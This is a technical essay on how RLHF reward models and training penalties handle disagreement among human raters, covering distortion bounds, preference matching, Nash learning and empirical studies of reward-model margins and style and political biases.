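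They also trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. The rate was 52% for a model trained only on judgments of helpfulness, 4% for one trained only on judgments of harmlessness, and 25% for one trained on both. This shows that hidden context can matter in a real reward model, but the context here was harder to infer than it normally is. In the original data, the prompt usually revealed which instruction the raters had followed, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons under the other instruction.

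### What comparisons can't reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no training method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Their proof uses two responses, A and B, where A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, B is worth 3 to half of the raters and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. If raters choose without error, both populations split 50:50. An algorithm must give the same output for both, so it is wrong about at least one, however much data it gets.

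The proof assumes that raters choose without error. If they did make errors, these two populations could be told apart, because a stronger preference would produce fewer errors. Gölz and colleagues show that such errors don't solve the problem in general, even when the developer knows k exactly.

A version of their construction with k = 4.6 shows why. Suppose 2.3% of raters value response A at 1 and all other responses at 0, while the remaining 97.7% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. When A is compared with another response, the small group nearly always picks A and the large group picks it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, and every pair of responses splits 50:50. But A has an average utility of 0.023, and each of the others has 0.0098. Because the votes would look the same whichever response had A's role, no method can do better than guess which one it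 is, and with many responses the guess is nearly always wrong.

What gets lost is again the strength of preference. A difference in utility of 0.01 moves a rater's choice probability by about k/4 times 0.01. A difference of 1 moves it by σ(k) − 1/2, which is much less than k/4 because the logistic curve flattens out. Per unit of utility, weak preferences therefore have more influence on the vote than strong ones. The ratio between the two rates is

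D = (k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

This is close to 1 when k is small and close to k/2 when k is large.

Gölz and colleagues use this ratio to bound what they call distortion. For a given population, they divide the highest average utility any permitted policy could reach by the average utility of the policy the method produces. A method's distortion is the largest value of this quotient over all populations. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the best possible distortion is 1. The paper compares RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which uses the pairwise win rates directly instead of first turning them into scores.

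| Method | Without a KL constraint | With a KL constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per rater | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF | At least about k for large k, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with k |

With k = 4.6, D is 2.34 and D² is 5.5. So in the worst case, Nash learning would achieve about 43% of the best possible average utility, and RLHF without a constraint would achieve at least 18%. If each rater gives several comparisons, a more elaborate method might do better than D by using the links between a rater's comparisons, but RLHF and Nash learning wouldn't.

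The exponential result for RLHF comes from a population in which a tiny group of raters decides the outcome. In an example with three responses and k = 10, one rater in 4,400 values B at 1 and the others at 0. Everyone else values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Nearly all comparisons of A or B are against C, and both lose almost every time. But B gets a higher score than A, because the tiny group's votes for B slightly outnumber the extra votes A gets from everyone else for being slightly better liked than B. The policy can't switch to C, because the reference policy almost never gives C and the KL constraint keeps it rare. RLHF therefore moves nearly all of the probability to B, although A has more than 400 times the average utility.

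The example requires raters who err less than once in 20,000 comparisons between their best and worst options, and developers who collect comparisons on responses very different from those the reference policy gives. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to the second requirement. (Haghtalab co-wrote both papers.) They study RLHF with a cap on the reward scores and find that, in a representative setting, distortion grows roughly in proportion to kB, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the distribution of compared responses and the reference policy's distribution. When the two distributions match, as they do if a developer collects comparisons between the reference policy's own responses, distortion is of order k, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. The loss from strength of preference remains, but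 RLHF's worst case then doesn't grow much faster than its rivals'.

All of these bounds apply to the policy that training would produce at its optimum, so they don't cover slow learning. In the handgun example with k = 20, RLHF without a penalty would eventually produce a policy that gives only the neutral answer, which achieves the highest possible average utility. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the policy gives that answer 42% of the time, and a short training run might hardly change it.

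Real preferences may also lead to much less distortion than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They derived one error-free comparison from each person's ratings, trained policies on the comparisons alone, and measured average utility on held-out ratings. The theory gives no guarantee for error-free choices, because D grows without limit. Nash learning nevertheless had an average distortion of only 1.28 for the worst-served of six overlapping groups, such as coffee experts or people with children. A policy that took group membership into account achieved 1.08.

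An untrained policy that served all four coffees equally often scored 1.12 on the same measure, better than Nash learning. Training raised utility for the population as a whole but lowered it for several groups. This supports the concern that pooling hurts some people, though the losses were modest and people don't feel as strongly about coffee as some do about abortion.

### Whether strength of preference should count

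The argument so far treats average utility as the right standard. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends this with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences over gambles obey the usual axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences do too, and that society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. Developers must still decide how to compare one person's utility with another's. Gölz and colleagues limit everyone's utility to a scale from 0 to 1, which caps how much any one person can count.

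Without such a limit, a small group with extreme preferences could determine the answers. Suppose that 1% of raters value an answer insulting a religious minority at 100, and everyone else values it at −1. Its average utility is +0.01, so a method that maximized average utility would choose it over saying nothing. Borda count would rank it near the bottom. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous."

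This is a good reply to the claim that pooled scores should always track average utility, but it doesn't justify the scores in the Pell Grant case, where a small group also has strong preferences and a large group has weak ones. The cases differ because low-income students need the information, while the raters who enjoy the insult have no comparable claim to it. No way of adding up preferences captures that difference, whether it counts votes or sums utilities, so a developer who wants to help the students without indulging the bigots has to decide which preferences deserve weight.

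Asking raters how strongly they feel would also give them a reason to exaggerate, but Borda count can reward dishonest answers too. In the handgun example, suppose that camp 1 has 60% of the raters and that nobody makes mistakes. The supporting answer wins with a Borda count of 0.57, and the neutral answer gets 0.50. If the members of camp 2 pretend to like the neutral answer best, it wins with 0.63, and they get an answer worth 0.8 to them instead of one worth 0. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites work on a training method that limits what raters can gain by manipulating their labels.

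Scores may hide what raters want, and this also complicates the obvious remedy for undertraining, which is to strengthen the signal on prompts with small margins. In the handgun example with k = 20, a stronger signal would help because the neutral answer has a tiny but correct lead. With error-free raters, there is no lead to strengthen, and any difference in the fitted scores would be noise. If a slim majority mildly opposed mentioning the Pell Grant, a stronger signal would only make the model stop telling the students about it sooner.

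## The view that a weak signal is the right response to disagreement

When raters split evenly between two answers about handguns, a reward model predicts their votes correctly only if it gives both answers the same reward. Developers asked the raters which answer the model should give, and as a group they didn't choose. Defenders of the weak signal conclude that developers have no mandate to train the model toward either side. Many committees treat a tied vote the same way, rejecting the motion and keeping the existing rule.

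A stronger signal would also need some basis for favoring one side. In a sample of 100 raters, the vote share has a standard error of five percentage points, so a 51:49 result is very weak evidence about which side would win in a larger group, and strengthening the signal would mostly amplify sampling error. A developer could decide independently which side is right, but the model would then learn the developer's politics from what is described as human feedback.

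The argument is strongest when raters are indifferent. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of two synonyms, where a model should keep using both if raters don't care which one appears in a sentence. The argument is harder to make when raters are polarized, since they care a great deal and might all accept a third answer. Its defenders can reply that a developer can't reliably identify that answer from anonymous votes, and so should ask openly for neutral answers if those are what the developer wants.

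### Teaching a reward model about disagreement

When a dataset contains only one judgment per pair, even a contested pair looks unanimous to the ordinary loss. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, therefore add an estimate of disagreement:

loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − t), where t = |v − n/2| / (n/2)

Here v is the number of votes for one of the two responses, out of n estimated votes. With ten votes, a 5:5 split gives t = 0, a 6:4 split gives 0.2 and a unanimous vote gives 1.

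The method deliberately makes reward training uneven by increasing the gradient on unanimous pairs. It doesn't pull the scores on contested pairs together, because at t = 0 its loss is the ordinary one. The gradient on the margin has size σ(t − m), where m is the winner's current lead. With a lead of 1, that is 0.27 for an evenly split pair and 0.50 for a unanimous one. Because all pairs train the same network, the contested ones then have less relative influence on it.

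Collecting several human judgments for every pair would have cost too much, so the researchers sampled ten synthetic votes per pair from Llama 3 70B. They fine-tuned a DeBERTa-V3 reward model on four preference datasets and tested it on 150 pairs, 25 each from those four datasets and two new ones. Three annotators estimated how ten people would split on each pair. The table gives the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions.

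| Test pairs | Ordinary loss | With disagreement term |
|---|---|---|
| Several acceptable answers (106 pairs) | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| One correct answer (44 pairs) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Datasets used in training (100 pairs) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| New datasets (50 pairs) | 0.38 | 0.49 |

On prompts with several acceptable answers, the average error in the predicted vote share fell from 26 to 23 percentage points. The gains are small and come from a small test. A correlation of about 0.6 on 106 pairs has a standard error of roughly 0.06, about the size of the improvement in correlation, though testing both models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

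The synthetic votes are also a weak point. Ten samples from one language model measure how uncertain that model is, which may have little to do with how much people disagree, and Padmakumar and colleagues warn that such votes can misrepresent groups of users. The formula for t also doesn't depend on which response the votes favor. If the human rater picked A and all ten synthetic votes went to B, t is still 1 and training pushes harder toward A. The experiments provide some evidence that a reward model can learn to be less confident where people disagree, but they don't include training a policy on its scores.

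### How β turns a narrow majority into a near-certain answer

A reward model can fit the vote exactly and still produce a policy that nearly always takes one side. Under the closed form given earlier, a policy that starts from an even mix of A and B ends up giving A with probability σ(m/β), so its odds of giving A are the vote's odds raised to the power 1/β.

| Vote for A | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 | Policy at β = 0.01 |
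|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. In that range, a 60:40 vote is enough to almost eliminate the minority's answer at the optimum.

Low values of β also magnify errors in the scores. Suppose that raters are exactly tied and the reward model mistakenly scores A 0.1 higher than B. The optimal policy gives A 73% of the time at β = 0.1 and almost always at β = 0.01. Defenders of the weak signal therefore need the errors in margins on contested prompts to be much smaller than β, which is hard to achieve with a reward model trained on sparse votes.

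The direction of the correction isn't always obvious, because the reward model's scores can be on the wrong scale. If regularization has shrunk every margin to a tenth of its proper size, β = 0.1 restores the original vote split. If the reward model has overfitted and its margins are too large, even β = 1 exaggerates the majority's share. Xiao and colleagues therefore suggest that β may be useful for calibrating an imperfect reward model.

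Researchers disagree about why minority answers are lost. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward causes the loss and the penalty merely opposes it. The second account fits the formula better, since removing the penalty leaves only the top-scoring answer. But Slocum and colleagues are right that the penalty has a single setting for keeping the policy varied and keeping it close to the reference, so a developer can't adjust one without changing the other.

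### Preference collapse and preference matching

The calculation so far assumed a reference policy that gives both answers equally often. If 60% of raters oppose a handgun ban, the model that argued for one in 70% of its answers before RLHF still does so 61% of the time after training at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it does so only 4% of the time, although 40% of raters want that answer. A β of about 0.32 would make the policy match the vote on this prompt, but the right value differs from prompt to prompt. If the vote is tied, the policy stays at 70% whatever β is.

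Xiao and colleagues use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the policy practically ignores minority preferences. They attribute it mainly to a lopsided reference policy. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the term for what happens without a KL penalty. To see how lopsided real reference policies are, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities. One response was usually far more probable than the other, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread.

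This doesn't show that the reference policies were one-sided in their opinions. As Xiao and colleagues note, the probability of a response tends to shrink exponentially with its length, so a short response can be millions of times more probable than a long one. A model could argue for each side half the time and still have extreme probability ratios between almost any two of its responses.

Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability. The policy now maximizes

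average of [r(x, y) − ln π(y | x)]

At the optimum, r − ln π has the same value for every response, because otherwise shifting probability toward a response with a higher value would improve the policy. So π is proportional to e^r. With two responses, A's probability is σ(m), which equals the share the reward model predicts.

Xiao and colleagues also show that this is essentially the only bonus that works. Let R(π) be any bonus that depends on a response's probability. For the optimum to be proportional to e^r, the bonus must satisfy

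R(π) + π · R′(π) = −ln π + constant

The left-hand side is the derivative of π · R(π), so integrating and dividing by π gives R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π. Neither constant affects which policy is best, because on average the first adds C₁ and the second adds C₂ times the number of possible responses, whatever the policy. Preference matching is equivalent to ordinary RLHF with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives every possible response equally often.

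That equivalence explains why the plain method failed in practice. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and nearly all the strings it could produce are gibberish. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over them, and the reward model doesn't reliably score them low enough. Perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, reached 2,344 for OPT-1.3B after preference matching, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Llama-2-7B did better, but one of its answers was the word "thank" repeated over and over.

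Xiao and colleagues therefore used a conditional version, which applies the entropy bonus only where the reference policy's probability is above a threshold, and the usual KL penalty elsewhere. They tried thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5. A whole response almost never has a probability that high, so they presumably applied the threshold to individual tokens in the experiments, whereas the proof concerns whole responses.

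### What the matching experiments measured

The experiments used the same Anthropic comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness that Siththaranjan and colleagues used. For each test prompt, Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses and computed how the policy divides its probability between them. They then computed the KL divergence between this division and the one the reward model implies, σ(m/β), and averaged it over all prompts. The table shows this average for the best threshold in each setting, where zero would be a perfect match.

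| Model | β | Standard RLHF | Conditional preference matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 |

The paper's headline improvements are 29% for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and 41% for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68. The OPT-1.3B result was measured at β = 0.1. Xiao and colleagues divide the reward by β before training, so at this setting a reward margin representing a 60:40 vote becomes a target of 98:2. The policy came closer to an exaggerated version of the reward model's preferences, which is nearly the opposite of protecting a minority. At β = 1, where the target is the plain vote, OPT-1.3B improved by 24%.

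Even in the best results, the policy is far from matching the reward model. If the reward model scored every pair as a tie and the policy put all of its probability on one response, the divergence would be ln 2, or 0.69, which is about the same as the best OPT score. A divergence of 1.57 would result if the policy put all of its probability on a response to which the reward model assigned only a 21% chance.

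The metric compares the policy with a reward model, not with people's votes, so it can't detect when the reward model misjudges how divided people are. It also compares individual strings, so length affects it for the reason given above. Conditional matching more than doubled the average length of responses in both headline settings. Entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 for Llama and from 1.85 to 1.71 for OPT, although the method was meant to make responses more varied. The experiments show that changing the penalty can bring a policy closer to its reward model by this measure, but not that the policy expressed contested views in the proportions that people hold them.

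### Separating variety from closeness to the reference

Slocum and colleagues extend the idea by giving the entropy bonus its own weight, α, while β sets only the pull toward the reference policy. The optimal policy then gives a response with vote share p a probability proportional to

π_ref^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

Setting α = β recovers standard RLHF. With α = 1, the model's answers match the split in the raters' votes, apart from a small tilt toward the reference model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the model that starts out arguing for a ban 70% of the time would do so 52% of the time after a tied vote, and 42% of the time if 40% of raters favored a ban.

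They tested the method on Mistral-7B, using a variant that trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Raising α made answers more varied, including the positions taken on a political questionnaire, and the text stayed more coherent than when they sampled more randomly from an ordinary model. But quality declined as α grew, so full proportionality lowered quality, and the best results came from values of α between β and 1.

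The drawback is easy to see on questions with a right answer. On easy grade-school math problems, the standard method solved 34% on the first try, while a more varied policy, with α only 10% above β, solved 24%. On hard problems with 128 tries, the more varied policy solved 58% and the standard one 49%. Variety helps if something can pick the correct answer out of many attempts, but a person who asks a chatbot a question usually gets only one answer.

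Proportional answers are also wrong when disagreement comes from carelessness. If 10% of raters misread a response and choose a false answer, preference matching makes the model give that false answer 10% of the time. A low β would suppress that answer. Slocum and colleagues note that favoring the majority can filter out random error. Xiao and colleagues require matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer, but someone has to identify those prompts, and vote shares alone aren't enough to do that.

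### The reference policy is not neutral

The committee analogy has a serious weakness, because a committee's existing rule usually comes from an earlier decision, whereas nobody chose the 70% in the handgun example. Leaving that figure alone preserves the influence of web text and of the people who wrote the supervised examples, and calling the result neutral hides that influence.

Defenders of the weak signal can reply that a stronger reward is the wrong way to correct the reference policy's bias. At β = 0.1, moving the policy from 70% to 50% would require a margin of −0.085 for the ban, as if only 48% of raters had supported it. The reward model would have to score a tied vote inaccurately, by just enough to cancel the bias. It is more honest to keep the score accurate and change the reference policy, or to weaken its influence as Slocum and colleagues do.

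I think this reply justifies the score, but it also means that the policy needs correcting. Removing the reference doesn't settle what "neutral" means either. Preference matching treats every string equally, so if a model can write three different arguments for a ban and one against, and all four get the same score, it will argue for a ban 75% of the time. A developer who wants an even balance of stances has to define the stances first.

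Training may shift a policy even when answers receive tied scores. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies tasks where every valid output earns the same reward, and argues that a small β can still drive a policy toward a few of those outputs. A real network can't represent the ideal spread across valid outputs exactly, and the policies that most reliably avoid invalid outputs tend to be very concentrated. This is a qualitative prediction about a different kind of task, but it suggests that training could narrow a model's answers to a contested question even if narrower answers earn no extra reward.

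### When random answers are acceptable

A model that matches an even vote picks at random between the camps' answers. For a drink recommendation, hearing "coffee" today and "tea" tomorrow does no harm, and across many users the suggestions reflect people's tastes.

Under the same procedure, one person would get a one-sided case that it is wrong to eat meat and the next a one-sided case that it isn't, with no sign that the case was chosen at random. In the earlier example where both camps value a neutral overview at 0.8 and their own side's answer at 1, preference matching with k = 1 gives the overview only 40% of the time. Average utility is then 0.62, compared with 0.8 for always giving the overview.

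*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a way to match the distribution of raters' preferences, but it accepts that on highly contested issues a neutral answer, or sometimes a refusal, is often safer than mirroring the population. It adds that a model becomes less useful if it refuses too readily.

The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes matching the population's shares of opinion from two other goals, covering the main views in one response and following a perspective the user specifies. Success at the first doesn't guarantee success at the others. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group support car-free streets. A model that swaps the two figures when asked to represent each group still matches the overall 50% support exactly.

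Random answers have some merit even on moral questions, because they give a minority a share of the output, which majority rule does not. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to provide such a share by inferring from comparisons how large each group of raters could be and making the policy proportional to those sizes. Their method includes a setting that trades proportionality against choosing the response that beats every other in pairwise votes.

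Nash learning tends toward majority rule. Without a KL penalty, if one response beats every other, even by only 51 to 49, the model always gives that response. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* that no smooth transformation of the win rates can guarantee exact preference matching in this framework. They assume that exact ties don't occur, because an odd number of raters can't tie and a more precise comparison could settle any remaining ties. This is reasonable if raters are unsure which answer is better, but if they are firmly and equally divided, a more precise comparison would only confirm the tie.

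## Are margins on contested prompts small in practice?

If raters split evenly and the reward model is trained on all their votes, theory predicts a margin near zero. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used two datasets, made up mostly of real user requests, in which several people had judged each pair of responses. They sorted the pairs by how much people agreed and compared the margins of trained reward models. They concluded that margins are about as large when people disagree as when they agree. If so, the first step of the argument, that contested prompts produce small margins, would be wrong.

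### What the raters disagreed about

MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four annotators. Annotators could significantly or slightly prefer either response, or call a tie. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. For each pair, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of both responses from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues took the difference between an annotator's two ratings as the preference.

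A pair counted as divided if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless they gave only ties and slight preferences. By this rule, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were divided. A division was substantial if each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, which was true of 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. They then checked on fresh samples that they could apply the categories consistently. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes.

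| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
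| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

In a typical case, the question is whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer is 356 words long while the other is 53. Some people like long answers and others don't, and that preference is probably stable, so Zhang and colleagues have good reason to reject the usual assumption that disagreement is noise. But none of the ten categories is a disagreement about a political or moral position, though the refusals come closest. For example, MultiPref includes a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, where one response rejects the idea and the other offers methods. The margins measured on these datasets are therefore better evidence about taste than about politics or morals.

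### How large the margins were

Zhang and colleagues trained one version of their Llama-3-8B-Instruct-based reward models on only the majority label for each pair, and another on every annotator's label separately. They tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset and also tested two large public reward models on MultiPref.

In the table, agreed pairs are those where nobody chose against the majority's preferred response, and tied pairs are those that most annotators called a tie. Percentages give the average predicted chance that the higher-scoring response wins. Plain numbers give the difference between the two scores. The last column gives the chance that a substantially divided pair has a smaller margin than a random pair from the rest. A value of 0.5 means that a small margin is no better than guessing at identifying divided pairs.

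| Dataset and reward model | Agreed pairs | Tied pairs | Detecting divided pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Nemotron 70B | 7.33 | 3.48 | 0.40 |
| MultiPref, Skywork 27B | 84% | 76% | 0.49 |
| MultiPref, Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 79% | 66% | 0.46 |
| MultiPref, Bradley–Terry, all labels | 67% | 58% | 0.44 |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75% | 67% | 0.48 |
| HelpSteer2, Bradley–Terry, all labels | 72% | 63% | 0.49 |
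| HelpSteer2, regression on ratings, majority labels | 1.57 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| HelpSteer2, regression on ratings, all labels | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The last column is never well above 0.5, as it would be if disagreement reliably shrank margins. The regression model with majority labels gave an average margin of 1.22 on divided pairs and 1.34 on the substantially divided ones. Zhang and colleagues consider such margins similar to those on agreed pairs.

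That reading goes too far for this model. The measure always subtracts the lower score from the higher one, so it can't be negative, and random error alone makes it positive. If the correct margin is zero and the model's errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average measured margin is about 0.8s. On tied pairs, where most annotators saw no difference between the responses, the regression model still gave a margin of 0.86. Measured from that baseline, the 1.22 for divided pairs is about halfway to the 1.57 for agreed ones.

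A slightly better comparison uses variances, because independent errors add to the variance of the margins. If the margins in each group follow a bell curve around zero and error explains all the spread on tied pairs, subtracting the error variance leaves a standard deviation of 1.08 for divided pairs, 1.29 for substantially divided pairs and 1.65 for agreed pairs. By this rough estimate, disagreement reduces the real margins by between a fifth and a third, a visible effect that still leaves them far from zero. This difference in margins would also explain why detection is no better than guessing, if the comparison group includes tied pairs with smaller margins as well as agreed pairs with larger ones.

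The MultiPref evidence is more favorable to Zhang and colleagues. They also had a language model judge the pairs and let it call a tie, so random error didn't automatically produce a winner. On MultiPref it picked a winner for 74% of divided pairs, 73% of agreed pairs and 43% of tied pairs. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57%, 65% and 52%, which again puts divided pairs about halfway between tied and agreed pairs.

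The "divided" group includes 3:1 votes, for which the Bradley–Terry formula gives a margin of ln 3, or 1.10, so theory doesn't predict a margin near zero for the group as a whole. Four raters are also too few to estimate a larger pool's preference well. If 80% of all raters prefer A, at least one of four will dissent 59% of the time. If the pool is split exactly in half, the four will still be unanimous one time in eight. These errors put some near-consensus pairs in the divided group and some contested pairs in the agreed group, which brings the two groups' average margins closer together.

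Larger panels reduce this problem. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent judgments per example on open-ended requests, which lowers the standard error of an even vote from 25 percentage points to 10. They found that reward models' scores match human ratings less well on responses that divide raters but have similar overall quality. Some of this is expected, because there is little difference in quality for the scores to track, but it suggests that the scores vary for reasons other than what raters want. Most of the disagreement here is probably also about taste, because 58% of the requests in the dataset involve creative writing.

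### How labeling exaggerates a lead

Part of the gap between theory and measurement arises before training. Majority labels leave out the dissenting votes on each pair, but the reward model can still learn about the disagreement from other prompts. If the annotator pool is evenly split on gun control, on some prompts the majority will favor a ban and on others it will oppose one, and across many prompts the labels cancel out.

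Majority labels from different panels don't cancel out if the pool of raters leans even slightly. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer A. A panel of five then has a majority for A 68% of the time, so a reward model trained on the majority labels of many such panels fits a margin of 0.77, instead of the 0.41 it would fit to individual votes. When the share of raters who prefer A is close to 50%, taking the majority of five multiplies the margin by almost 1.9.

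Some developers go further and drop disputed pairs. The original public release of HelpSteer2 had about 10,000 samples because preprocessing removed those with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to get the annotations for the excluded samples to study them. If a filter kept only pairs on which all n raters agreed, the odds for A in the remaining data would be (p/(1 − p))ⁿ, where p is the share of the rater pool that prefers A. The fitted margin would then be n times as large as without the filter.

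| Share of the pool preferring A | Margin, all votes kept | Margin, majority label of five | Margin, only unanimous panels of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.77 | 2.03 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.79 | 6.93 |

HelpSteer2's filter was milder than this, so it would have had a smaller effect. But filters can also remove a contested question from the data altogether, for instance when every panel on it is split. The margin on that question then depends entirely on what the reward model has learned from the rest of the data.

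Keeping every vote, the obvious improvement, reduced margins in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but it did so for agreed and tied pairs alike. On MultiPref, the predicted chance of winning fell from 79% to 67% for agreed pairs and from 66% to 58% for tied ones, and small margins still didn't identify divided pairs. A reward model that also predicts how much raters' judgments vary did better. Majority labels can therefore explain why margins are too large in general, but the reward models must also be poor at distinguishing contested pairs from agreed ones.

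### What decides the score when stance cancels out

Since most pairs have no recorded vote share, a reward model has to generalize from features shared across prompts, such as length, formatting and tone. Preferences about these features are fairly consistent across thousands of ordinary prompts, so the model learns them well. Even if judgments about stance cancel out, the style features still affect the score.

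In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) tested a small public reward model on the Anthropic comparisons that had been part of its training data. In 26% of 160,800 pairs, the model scored the rejected response higher than the one the human had preferred. The researchers trace many of these cases to ambiguous pairs, since another language model, used as an independent labeler, also tended to disagree with the human there. A reward model that behaves like this fits unusual judgments poorly, as if they were errors, whether they come from carelessness or from a minority view.

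The same model scored eloquent responses 0.81 points higher than responses whose other features were the same. Read as a Bradley–Terry margin, that difference would turn an even vote into a predicted 69:31. It is about twenty times the margin from a 51:49 vote on stance, though it is not necessarily an error, since people may well prefer eloquent answers.

Reward models can also give style more weight than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewriting responses to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness. The rest of the content was kept as constant as possible. Three people judged each of 100 response pairs per feature. Averaged across the features, the preference models contradicted the human majority in 39% of cases, and for jargon and vagueness the reward models did so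 more than half the time. The presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a strong reward model's.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found a likely source in the training data. When only one of two responses used a list, human labelers had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The responses with lists may have been better in other ways, so this doesn't prove that labelers liked lists. But a reward model that learned only this pattern would give a list a margin of ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. Suppose it scored both stances on a handgun ban equally, but the answer in favor was a list and the answer against was prose. It would predict that labelers choose the list 65.5% of the time, and with β = 0.1, a policy that started from an even mix of the two answers would end up giving the list 99.8% of the time.

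Like differences in quality, the format bonus affects the policy's stance only if the policy formats the two sides differently, for instance by using lists to argue for a ban and prose to argue against it.

Extra training on examples that penalized the exaggerated features reduced conflict with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%. None of the rewritten pairs compared opposing political positions, so applying these results to contested questions is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, because even weak style features can outweigh a stance margin of a few hundredths.

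A reward model's margins can also come from the language model it starts from rather than from raters' choices. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two families, Llama and Gemma, on identical preference data. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher as answers to questions such as "What is the greatest thing ever?", while the Gemma-based models ranked words about love and relationships higher. The original language models already differed in the same way, and the difference was surprisingly durable under further preference training. The study compared rankings of words, not policy positions, but the result suggests that when comparisons don't settle a question of value, the outcome depends partly on the developer's choice of base model.

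### Reward models on political and moral pairs

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning political statements. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote both statements in each pair on the same topic, with instructions to keep style and length similar. All three reward models gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score.

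The lean varied a lot by topic. Combining the regression terms gives left-leaning statements an advantage of about 1.4 points on climate change and animal rights and 0.7 on gun control, while right-leaning statements have an advantage of 0.1 on taxation. These figures pool three models with different score scales, so the order of the topics is more informative than the sizes of the gaps.

The margins may not simply reflect a left-leaning majority of raters. Fulay and colleagues also trained reward models only to separate true statements from false ones, on four datasets from which they had removed the little political content they could find. No rater had compared political opinions in this training, yet the models still favored left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset. A simple model based on short word sequences didn't show the same pattern on three of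 the four datasets, so style is unlikely to explain most of the effect. On a topic like climate change, the left-leaning statement may also be more accurate, so some of the margin there could reflect accuracy, but the cause of the remaining effect is unclear.

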